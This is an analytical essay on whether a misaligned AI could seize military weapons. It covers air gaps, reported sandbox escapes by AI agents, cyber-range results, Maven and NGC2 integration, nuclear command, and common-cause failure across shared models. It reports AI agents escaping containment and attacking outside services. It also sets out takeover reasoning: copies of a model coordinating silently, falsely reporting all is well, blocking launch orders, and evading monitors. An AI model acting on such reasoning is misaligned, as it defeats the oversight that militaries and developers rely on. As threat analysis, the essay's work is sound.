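An AI system outside a true air gap would have the same difficulty. A frontier model typically takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and it needs specialised chips that the computer in a missile launcher doesn't have. The system would therefore have to send in something small, like Stuxnet, and would then lose contact with it. That could be enough to disable or destroy equipment, but it would be a poor way to command an army for months, because a commander has to receive reports and send new orders.

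Weapons have often been easier to break into than their owners believed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. GAO warned that even weapons with no internet connection could be open to attack. Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. That objection may be fair where testers began with more access than an enemy would have, but an enemy would also have far more time. The Pentagon may have fixed many of these faults since 2018, but it keeps weapons in service for decades.

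### AI systems that got out

The best evidence about AI systems themselves comes from companies that tried to contain them. Developers run risky tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which a model should not be able to affect anything else. Escaping a sandbox is the reverse of breaching an air gap, because the model starts inside and has to get out.

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. They also reached four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

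California sued OpenAI over this in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part, whereas early commentary had counted two, that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 escapes from containment in total. No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The complaint also rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and blames a flawed test environment with too little oversight. Armies have flawed environments too, so this explanation is less reassuring for military systems than it sounds.

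A second failure came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This time monitors caught it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company had added since July. It now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to break out. The July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI did not claim that its improved environments were impossible to breach.

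The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests of hacking ability. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with something the target will later install. Such attacks matter for isolated networks because those networks also run software written outside them.

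None of these environments was a true air gap. Each had some connection to the outside that its operators believed they had closed off. A computer with no cable or radio cannot be misconfigured in this way, but a large classified network has many settings and connections, so it is more like a sandbox than an isolated computer.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder test called Zero Energy, a *cyber range*, or simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find one the designers had missed.

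The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. All three models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Progress has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a small, weakly defended network, though AISI recorded only three successes in ten attempts.

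The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The missing safeguards matter less for takeover than for ordinary crime, since their main purpose is to stop users from getting help with attacks, but the lack of defenders matters a good deal.

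OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An intruder detected immediately would have about an hour, a fifth of the length of the five-hour run. An intruder that went unnoticed for two and a half days could have completed nearly four runs of median length.

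Zero Energy also simulated a company's network, not a weapon's. The same family of models does worse on tougher targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. OpenAI nonetheless rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The rating is compatible with Irregular's result, because a model might break into many hardened systems and still fail on the hardest. Presumably some weapons are among the systems such a model could break into and others are among those it could not.

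### What separation costs an intruder

At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. But more computing doesn't get an attacker across an air gap. Somebody has to carry something in, and the attacker may wait months for that person to make a mistake. Each failure also gives the defenders a chance to notice.

A little arithmetic shows what this protection is good for. Suppose an army has 50 separate networks, and a misaligned system has a 5 per cent chance of getting into each one unnoticed. The chance that it gets into at least one is

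1 − 0.95^50,

or about 92 per cent. On average it would get into two or three. But if its successes are independent of one another, its chance of getting into half of them is practically zero. Separation is therefore a poor defence against spying, for which one network may be enough, and a much better defence against the capture of an army. The calculation fails if one flaw opens many networks at once.

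Some military equipment is hard to hack because it is so old. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays orders to its nuclear forces. The officer whose squadron maintained it said, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." That was a slight exaggeration, since Stuxnet infected computers at Natanz that were not on the internet either, but a program written for modern machines could do little on a computer from the 1970s.

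Military automation removes the protection that older machines have against hackers. A drone that picks its own targets has to carry a modern processor and receive new software whenever the enemy changes tactics, which in Ukraine can be every few weeks. An army could keep its old machines out of hackers' reach for another thirty years, but it would still need crews to operate them.

AI can also strengthen the barriers. In a two-week exercise, engineers at AISI used several frontier models to search a copy of their own research platform for errors. They found and fixed several, including one nobody had noticed that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. OpenAI argues that, for a brief period, AI now helps defenders more than attackers. It also expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. This is a problem for a military worried about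 misalignment, because a model that searches a weapon network for flaws needs deep access to it and would find any flaws before the military's staff knew about them. Having models from different developers check one another's work would help, provided they didn't share the same fault.

### Models inside the gap

The United States has been putting frontier models on isolated networks since at least 2024. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies that handle top-secret material. The model could read files but did not learn from them. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, the maker of Maven, announced that Claude models would run in an environment approved for data up to Secret. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work including strategic planning, operational support and intelligence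 analysis. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The Pentagon was changing which AI models it used for classified work in autumn 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon expected to have moved all this work off the company's models by October. It had also begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Outsiders can say with confidence that frontier models are used at the Secret level and above, but they can't tell how much depends on them, because the Pentagon doesn't publish a full list of which model does which classified job.

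GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general portal for chatbots. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent 2026) reported its expansion to three companies' models in August. The military's version of ChatGPT is approved only for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By September the portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A misaligned model there could learn a lot about how the Pentagon works and mislead many people, but it would still be outside the classified networks.

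A model deployed on a classified network doesn't have to break in, because officials approved it and technicians transferred it there. Technicians can scan its files for known malicious code, but the scan would miss a goal that arose in training, because such a goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably.

Access to a classified network still doesn't, by itself, give a model control of weapons. A model that summarises intelligence at the Secret level can't fire a howitzer operated by a crew unless people act on what it writes or its network is linked to the weapon.

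The gap still restricts a model after installation. A copy inside can't rent more computing power, move money or receive instructions from copies outside. Two copies of the same model might independently choose the same moment to act, perhaps by waiting for a major public event. But neither could know whether the other had been retrained or removed, and a copy that acted alone would expose both. The military also decides when the inside copy is updated, so that copy may fall behind the models defenders use elsewhere.

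Isolation limits what a model can do more than what it can infer. When AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with access to military documents would have far more information from which to infer its situation.

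An air gap also restricts the developer. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither safeguard works across an air gap. The military could run the same monitoring itself, which OpenAI estimated in August would take roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Developers could also send staff with security clearances. But the records would be secret, so the developer's researchers would not ordinarily see them and might never learn that the model had behaved strangely.

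Removing a bad model from a classified network would also take longer. A developer that discovered a hidden goal in a public chatbot could withdraw the chatbot the same day, but here somebody has to persuade the military, test a replacement and carry it in. Officials were still finishing the migration away from Anthropic in September, even though they had fast-tracked it. That migration was not prompted by a hidden goal.

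AI may also soon help to decide what information can cross an air gap, because a document's classification determines which networks it may sit on. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind the programme, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction", and people plausibly do classify too much and too slowly. But if a misaligned model could lower a document's classification without a person checking, it could move information across the gap without a breach.

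### Nuclear command

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communication links and procedures a government uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and pass on the order. It is the strictest case of separation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre describes its central difficulty as the "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons must always fire on an authorised order and never fire without one. Safeguards against an unauthorised launch tend to make an authorised one harder.

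Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for using AI in nuclear early warning. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and better sensors and faster analysis could give them more time and fewer false alarms. Both superpowers have long used some automation. But he worries that a machine in Petrov's place in 1983 would have followed its program without checking whether the alarm made sense. His interviewer objected that today's language models, unlike software with fixed rules, can reason about such things. That is a fair objection about malfunctions, but it doesn't address misalignment, since a misaligned model might understand the stakes and report an attack anyway.

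Governments have mostly kept people in control of the final step in launching nuclear weapons. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if a first strike killed the leadership, but they built one that left the launch to officers in a bunker. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

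The 2022 pledge is the stronger of the two because it includes the word "informing". Under the wording that Biden and Xi agreed, AI could produce everything on a president's screen as long as the president made the choice. Neither statement is a treaty, and no inspector checks compliance with either. The Federation of American Scientists' May 2026 report *Converging Risks* recommends firmer controls for military and nuclear-adjacent AI, including independent review, audit logs and stricter approval for riskier uses.

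Launching nuclear weapons would be a bad way for a misaligned system to take over a country, since it would wreck the power stations and factories the system needs. Blocking a launch could be more useful, because a system that could stop authorised orders from getting through would take away a government's last threat without firing anything. It would only have to defeat the requirement that weapons always work when their use is authorised, not the requirement that they never work otherwise. Old, separate and duplicated communication links make this hard, but modernisation could make it easier if the new links share software.

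A misaligned system that could do neither might still try to deceive the people in charge with a false warning, and an air gap around the launch controls would not prevent that.

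## Separate military systems and the networks that join them

A misaligned system that got into one military network would have only what that network could reach, while other units went on using their own radios, software and passwords. The fourth premise holds that this *fragmentation* won't keep a misaligned system from the weapons. That is becoming more plausible inside the US military, because the Pentagon is spending billions of dollars to join its systems together, but it is much less plausible across rival powers.

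### Three levels of fragmentation

Systems within a single service may not work together. According to DefenseScoop, the US Army used to keep *fires* (its artillery and missiles) and intelligence separate on its network, which made it hard to get an analyst's discovery to the gunners in time.

Services and allies also have trouble connecting their systems. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, some soldiers ashore could not talk by radio to the Navy ships supporting them. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that a project to connect US commands with their partners' networks had no clear standard for when it would be ready.

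Rival states deliberately keep their forces separate. A Chinese officer cannot order an American destroyer to fire, and reforming military purchasing will not change that.

### An accidental safeguard

The Army's systems are separate because the Army bought them one at a time from different companies, not because anyone divided them to guard against AI takeover. Marino (2026), in *Accelerating Transformation*, quotes a defence executive who says that an army can't get an integrated solution by "buying from three different places".

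This separation still protects against a single controller. An intruder that has worked out how to send false orders to the artillery has to start again with air defence, which has different message formats, passwords and connections. Each attempt takes time and may alert somebody, and the units the intruder hasn't captured can fight back.

When two systems aren't connected, people often carry information between them. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has described staff moving data on detected targets by hand among eight or nine systems. The work is tedious, but a person who retypes a target's coordinates might notice that they belong to a hospital.

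Unfamiliar formats are a weaker barrier to AI than to human hackers, since a capable model might learn in hours what would take a person months. The lack of a connection is a barrier to both. Fragmentation also hampers the defenders. If the headquarters fell, loyal units with incompatible radios would find it harder to warn one another. They would also find it harder to learn that other units were refusing orders, and soldiers are more likely to refuse when they can see others doing so.

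### How a networked kill chain works

A *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. US doctrine names six steps. On a network that uses the Maven Smart System, they might run as follows:

1. *Find.* A drone films a truck, and software draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.
2. *Fix.* Other sensors establish exactly where the truck is.
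3. *Track.* The network updates the truck's position on everybody's map as it moves.
4. *Target.* An officer decides to attack. Maven suggests nearby aircraft, guns or missiles and compares how far away each is, how soon it could strike and how much fuel it would need.
5. *Engage.* The officer chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. *Assess.* A drone or satellite looks again to see what the strike hit.

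The details about Maven come from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on public demonstrations and the company's documents. The sensor and the weapon can belong to different services. In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or Air Force jet detects a target and ground forces strike it.

A *combat cloud* is a shared network through which the sensors, weapons and commanders of many units exchange data and tasks. France, Germany and Spain have planned one to connect their future fighter aircraft with drones. Its main advantage is that it allows more combinations of sensor and weapon. Ten sensors that each serve one weapon make ten possible kill chains, but connecting every sensor to all ten weapons makes a hundred. An enemy who destroys one sensor then breaks ten of those chains, but every weapon can still use the other nine sensors.

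A shared layer of data also saves work. Linking every pair of ten systems directly takes 45 links (10 × 9 / 2), while linking each system to a common layer takes only ten. However, an intruder that could alter the common layer could alter what all ten systems receive.

The US Joint Fires Network is already close to a combat cloud. It puts the tasks for striking targets into a common data layer and gives its users a common picture of the battlefield (Blumenstein, 2026, *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*).

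### Maven and the joint command network

The Pentagon plans to connect its forces through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a "network of networks" that would link all the military's sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Maven Smart System is becoming its user interface. By 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

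The war with Iran sped up Maven's spread. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and roughly twice as many by September. In the first 24 hours of the war, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Harper reports that Stanley told a conference the total reached 13,000 in 38 days.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using Maven by March. These headquarters direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a *program of record*, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then requested over $1.5 billion to expand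 access to Maven. The Pentagon's budget documents describe a move from "fragmented deployments" to "a single pane of glass".

Maven also reduces the number of people between a sensor and a weapon. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 staff to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 and is often considered the most efficient in US history. A misaligned system would have to get a false target past far fewer people in the smaller cell, though most of the 2,000 probably had no power to stop a strike.

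Maven, however, has separate versions on different networks. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that Marines can now get accounts on the unclassified, secret and top secret versions, depending on which networks they are allowed to use. An intruder in the unclassified version would still have to get into the others.

The military's supply systems are less integrated than its targeting systems. Stanley said that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply chains back to the factories. If a misaligned system captured Maven today, choosing targets might therefore be much easier for it than keeping an army fuelled and armed.

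Outsiders know little about how secure Maven is. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official suspects that the rush to build it left many security flaws, but cites no specific flaw.

### Delta and the allies' networks

Ukraine's counterpart is Delta, a system that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map. Soldiers can open it on an ordinary laptop or tablet. In 2023 the government allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach it.

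Moving the servers did not protect Delta's users from deception. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported that hackers were using a hijacked defence ministry email account to send them fake notices about security certificates. Anyone who followed the instructions installed software that stole files. Because Delta's users had passwords and could make mistakes, the hackers did not have to break into the system itself. An AI system could write many such messages and tailor each one to its reader.

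America's allies are adopting American software. In November 2026, Poland signed a contract for Maven (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). NATO has its own version, which has security approval for classified networks and permission to run in exercises and real missions, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

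Two armies can buy the same software and remain separate. Poland can run Maven on its own servers without giving anyone in Washington the power to command a Polish battery. But shared software makes the two forces easier to connect later, and an attacker might be able to use the same flaw to break into both.

### The Army's warning about its own network

A leaked memo about the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the best public evidence of how badly a new command network can begin. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers: radios and satellites that move information, computers that store it, a common data layer that organises it, and applications that show it to soldiers. The weapons maker Anduril leads the team that built the main prototype, with Palantir among its partners.

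On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". An enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) lists the reasons:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance.
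- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

*Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the memo also warned of insider threats. Those faults would have been close to ideal for a misaligned system, because a model that the Army had installed to summarise supply reports might also have been able to read the artillery's plans, and nobody could later have checked whether it had.

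The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped find and reduce the risks. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company had simply turned on security features missing from the first prototype. This is plausible, but it means that soldiers could have received a network with its protections switched off.

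By August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously and reviewing the code of every application before admitting it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a test in which monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. This monitoring is an improvement over having no logs, but it would work less well against a model that gave bad advice while staying within its permissions, since a scanner would detect nothing unusual in its behaviour.

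NGC2 now brings together more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. The variety is mostly in this top layer. The Army had two competing prototypes, one from Anduril's team and one from Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of a single common data baseline, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). If somebody corrupted that shared data, all the applications could display the same false picture.

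### Five systems and one gateway

Suppose an army has five separate systems, for artillery, air defence, drones, supply and headquarters. A misaligned system has a probability of 0.2 of capturing each one, and success against one makes success against another no more likely. It captures all five with probability

0.2^5 = 0.00032,

or about once in 3,000 attempts. It captures at least one with probability

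1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

Suppose the army instead puts all five systems behind one shared gateway, which is the only way in and which the attacker also has a 0.2 chance of capturing. The chance of losing all five is then 0.2, which is 625 times the earlier figure. However, a breach of any kind is less likely than with separate systems, and the average number of captured systems is one in both cases.

| Arrangement | At least one lost | At least three lost | All five lost |
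|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate systems | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.00032 |
| One gateway as the only way in | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five entrances and no internal barriers | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Like air gaps, separation between military systems is a poor defence against spies but a better one against takeover. How much better depends on how much of the army the attacker needs. If any three systems would be enough, the gateway makes the attacker about three and a half times as likely to succeed.

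The bottom row combines the weaknesses of separate and connected systems. The army connects its systems but leaves all the old entrances open, so an intruder in one system can move freely to the rest. Fortune (2016) reported a similar concern at the Pentagon, whose testers had found weaknesses in an earlier Army network and warned that these weaknesses put the entire defence network at risk because so many systems were interconnected.

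Defenders of integration can fairly argue that one gateway is easier to guard than five, because the best staff and tools can all be assigned to it. But to make total loss as unlikely as with five separate systems, the gateway would have to withstand all but one in 3,125 attacks. The separate systems would have less of an advantage if all five ran the same faulty software.

### Sharing data and sharing the authority to fire

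A network can send an artillery crew a target's location without being able to fire the gun. If the crew sees the target on a shared map but takes orders only from its own commander, over a different line, an intruder who breaks into the map can show the crew false information but can't give it orders.

Delta mostly shares information, and Ukrainian pilots still fly most of the drones. Maven also lets its users order a strike on the same screen that shows them the target. The Joint Fires Network carries tasks as well as data.

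A network that carries orders to weapons becomes more dangerous as those weapons become more automated, even if its software doesn't change, because an uncrewed weapon has no crew who could refuse an order. An army could approve a network for passing orders to crews and attach drones to it five years later, without anyone deciding to give the network authority to fire.

Scharre, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, explains why networking military machines could concentrate command. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no person could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Networked machines would not have that limit, so a swarm of 10,000 drones could coordinate as a single force. Whoever captured its controls would not need hundreds of obedient officers to pass orders down. Such swarms are still some way off. Most of Ukraine's drones do not cooperate with one another, and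 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, according to Steckler.

A system that can falsify shared data can do harm even without authority to fire. A false report led US forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. But a system that can only deceive has to keep people believing it, and a phone call to an observer who can see the road may expose an invented convoy. When several units rely on one shared map, fewer of them will have an independent observer to call.

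### Slow integration and networks that survive damage

Plans to connect all military systems often fail. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that six years into the joint effort to connect them, the services were working "largely in isolation" and without clear goals. GAO expected the capability to arrive slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". In August 2026, people familiar with Maven told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed little progress beyond scattered deployments.

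The Army hopes to give NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get it and when, and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the first division costs more than $1 billion. During an exercise in the Mojave Desert in summer 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the network, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

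Those whiteboards are a modest safeguard, since nobody can alter them remotely. But the Army kept them because the training was unfinished, and it will presumably get rid of them. Most of the remaining fragmentation also exists because work is unfinished, and it protects the United States only until a programme that Congress keeps funding succeeds. Maven's growth in 2026 shows that a war can speed up that work. A misaligned system also wouldn't need the whole plan to succeed, only connections among the forces that could decide the outcome.

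Military networks are also built to keep working when an enemy destroys part of them. The Army wants NGC2 to run with or without a connection to the cloud, and it tests the network when communications are weak or blocked. A division that can fight on its own is harder to paralyse by capturing its headquarters. If its officers learned of the capture, they could disconnect and keep control of their weapons.

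This resilience is much less useful against false orders. A network that finds a new route around a destroyed relay will deliver a forged message by that route too. Scharre imagines future swarms with "self-healing" communications, which would resist jamming very well but would also make it very hard to cut off a swarm that had turned against its owners.

### Rival forces as a check

An AI that captured all of the American armed forces would not have achieved a full takeover, because China, Russia and others would still have armies and nuclear weapons under human control. Those governments would have strong reason to resist an AI that tried to rule them too. Integrating American military systems would not remove this check, and the division between national militaries may well be the most durable form of fragmentation.

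Keeping national militaries separate offers only limited protection against AI takeover. If a misaligned AI system captured one state, a rival government might not understand what had happened, especially if the captured state's president still appeared on television. If it did understand, it might still prefer a truce to a nuclear war. That would leave the system in control of one large country, with time to build more factories and weapons.

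Rivalry also encourages the automation that makes capture possible. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but made bad choices.

Another reply is that misaligned systems on several sides might cooperate. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems strike a secret bargain and build a joint successor. Such a bargain could be attractive to both. Suppose, for example, that each system has a 10 per cent chance of winning everything alone, while together they have a 60 per cent chance and would split the result equally. If the bargain is reliable, each can expect 30 per cent of everything, three times what it could expect alone.

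But neither system could be sure of the other. Let *k* be the chance that the other one accepts the offer and keeps its word, and suppose that an offer which goes wrong ruins the system that made it. Making the offer is worthwhile only if

0.3k > 0.1,

so *k* must be more than one third. The other system might be loyal to its government and report the approach. It might also accept and then cheat, and there is no court to enforce the deal. Human rivals have the same problem and use inspections to reduce it. AI systems might inspect one another's code, though each would have to trust that it was seeing the code that was actually running.

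To coordinate, AI systems on opposing sides would also need a way to communicate. Their military networks don't connect, so they would have to use the internet, messages between governments, or people who didn't know they were passing information along. Some coordination might not require communication, since each system could gain by giving its own government alarming warnings, as both sides' systems do in *AI 2027*.

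## Reliance on one AI model across many military functions

An army could keep its artillery, supply and air defence networks separate and still install the same AI model on all three. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many applications, so one model might draft supply plans, summarise intelligence and propose targets. Any defect in the model may carry over to everything built on it. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one shared defect makes several systems fail at once.

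Separating networks gives little protection against a hostile goal in a shared model. An intruder has to break into each network, but the army itself installs the model on all of them. In the earlier example of five separate systems, an attacker captured all five only about once in 3,000 attempts, because capturing one did not make capturing another more likely. Copies of one model share the same goals, so if there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hostile goal, there is also a 5 per cent chance that all five copies have it.

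The last part of the fourth premise is that using several suppliers won't keep a misaligned system away from the weapons either. Whether that is true depends on how similar the suppliers' models are, and in what respect.

### Shared bugs, vulnerabilities and goals

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping work at unrelated airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. A similar bug in an AI model used across a military could disable air defence and supply at the same time, which would be very useful to an enemy. But the crashed computers took no further action, and seizing a country would take more than a shared bug, because it requires different actions in different places and a bug repeats one mistake wherever the same conditions arise.

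An attacker who finds a vulnerability shared by many systems can use it against all of them. In December 2021, researchers disclosed such a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to keep records. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Language models also have weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document. An attacker could use such a weakness to direct many systems that run the same model, but would have to get the instructions to each one, so air gaps and separate networks would still be an obstacle.

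Copies of one model that share a hidden goal could coordinate without an attacker or any communication between them, which a shared bug or vulnerability could not make them do. Suppose the copies work in supply, air defence and headquarters, on three unconnected networks. The supply copy could withhold fuel from the units most likely to resist, while the air defence copy ignored certain aircraft and the headquarters copy reported to commanders that all was well. These actions would fit together because each copy can work out how to serve the goal from its own position. The copies might even act at the same time, since they reason alike and each can try to predict when the others will act.

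However, the copies would have to pursue the same outcome to act together. If each one pursues a high score for itself, they have the same kind of goal but no common purpose. Copies on isolated networks might act together once, but running a campaign for months looks much harder because they couldn't tell one another when plans went wrong.

### Christiano's argument about many systems failing at once

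Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, thinks the most likely catastrophe involves many deployed systems rather than one system that outwits everybody. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he imagines a world in which AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most computer code and would fight any war. Few people in this world still understand these fields in detail, so developers train the systems by letting them act and rewarding them if the outcome looks good.

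People in this world also rely on AI to catch bad AI. AI systems do most of the monitoring, and they would do much of the law enforcement and fighting. One misbehaving system is not much of a problem, because the others would oppose it or alert somebody. But if all these systems have the same fault, nobody is left to stop them. Christiano expects people to rely on AI in this way even in futures that go well, so he thinks the outcome depends on whether the systems would ever all try to disempower humanity.

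Misaligned AI systems might all start misbehaving at about the same time because they would all get the opportunity then. While takeover is impossible, a misaligned system would only lose by trying, so it behaves well. Once the systems could succeed by acting jointly, each has a reason to try if it expects the others to. Singh found the same coordination game in coups, with brigades as the players. The game has two stable states, one in which every system behaves because the others would crush it if it didn't, and one in which no system is deterred because each expects the rest to join in. Christiano thinks a war could tip the world from the first state to the second by making problems harder for people to notice and correct. Strange behaviour by a few systems could also start a cascade into the second state if it convinced others that people were losing control.

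Training could make this worse. If developers penalise every small misdeed they catch, a system may learn to behave well, or to misbehave only on a scale that nobody could correct. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely.

Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at tens of per cent. He thought people would probably have been fine even if every deep-learning system in use in 2023 had turned on humanity, and he expected experiments to give clear warning if the problem was real. An audience member asked whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano replied that it depends on the systems' goals. A system whose only goal was to control one computer for 30 seconds would cause small, local failures. Those failures would be useful evidence, unless developers simply trained the systems not to show them.

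Christiano was describing a whole economy, but the argument applies especially well to an army that uses few models. If one copy of a model proposes targets and another checks them, the second may catch random errors, but if it shares a hidden goal with the first, it would approve a hostile proposal. Copies would also find the coordination game easier than models from different companies would, because each copy can predict the others from what it would do itself. Using several suppliers could therefore hinder a joint takeover even if all their models were misaligned.

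### The common-cause calculation

Suppose an army gives a third of its functions to each of three suppliers' models, and each model has a 0.05 chance of having a hostile goal. (All the figures here are invented.) If these failures are independent, the chance that all three models are hostile is

0.05^3 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that 40 per cent of each model's failure probability comes from a cause common to all three, such as a training method that every company uses. This cause has a probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and all three models fail when it occurs. The chance that all three fail without it is only about 0.00003, so the total is about 0.02, some 160 times the earlier figure. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use the same method for backup pumps and generators, which may all fail for the same reason.

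| Arrangement | At least a third of functions hostile | At least two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three models, independent failures | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.000125 |
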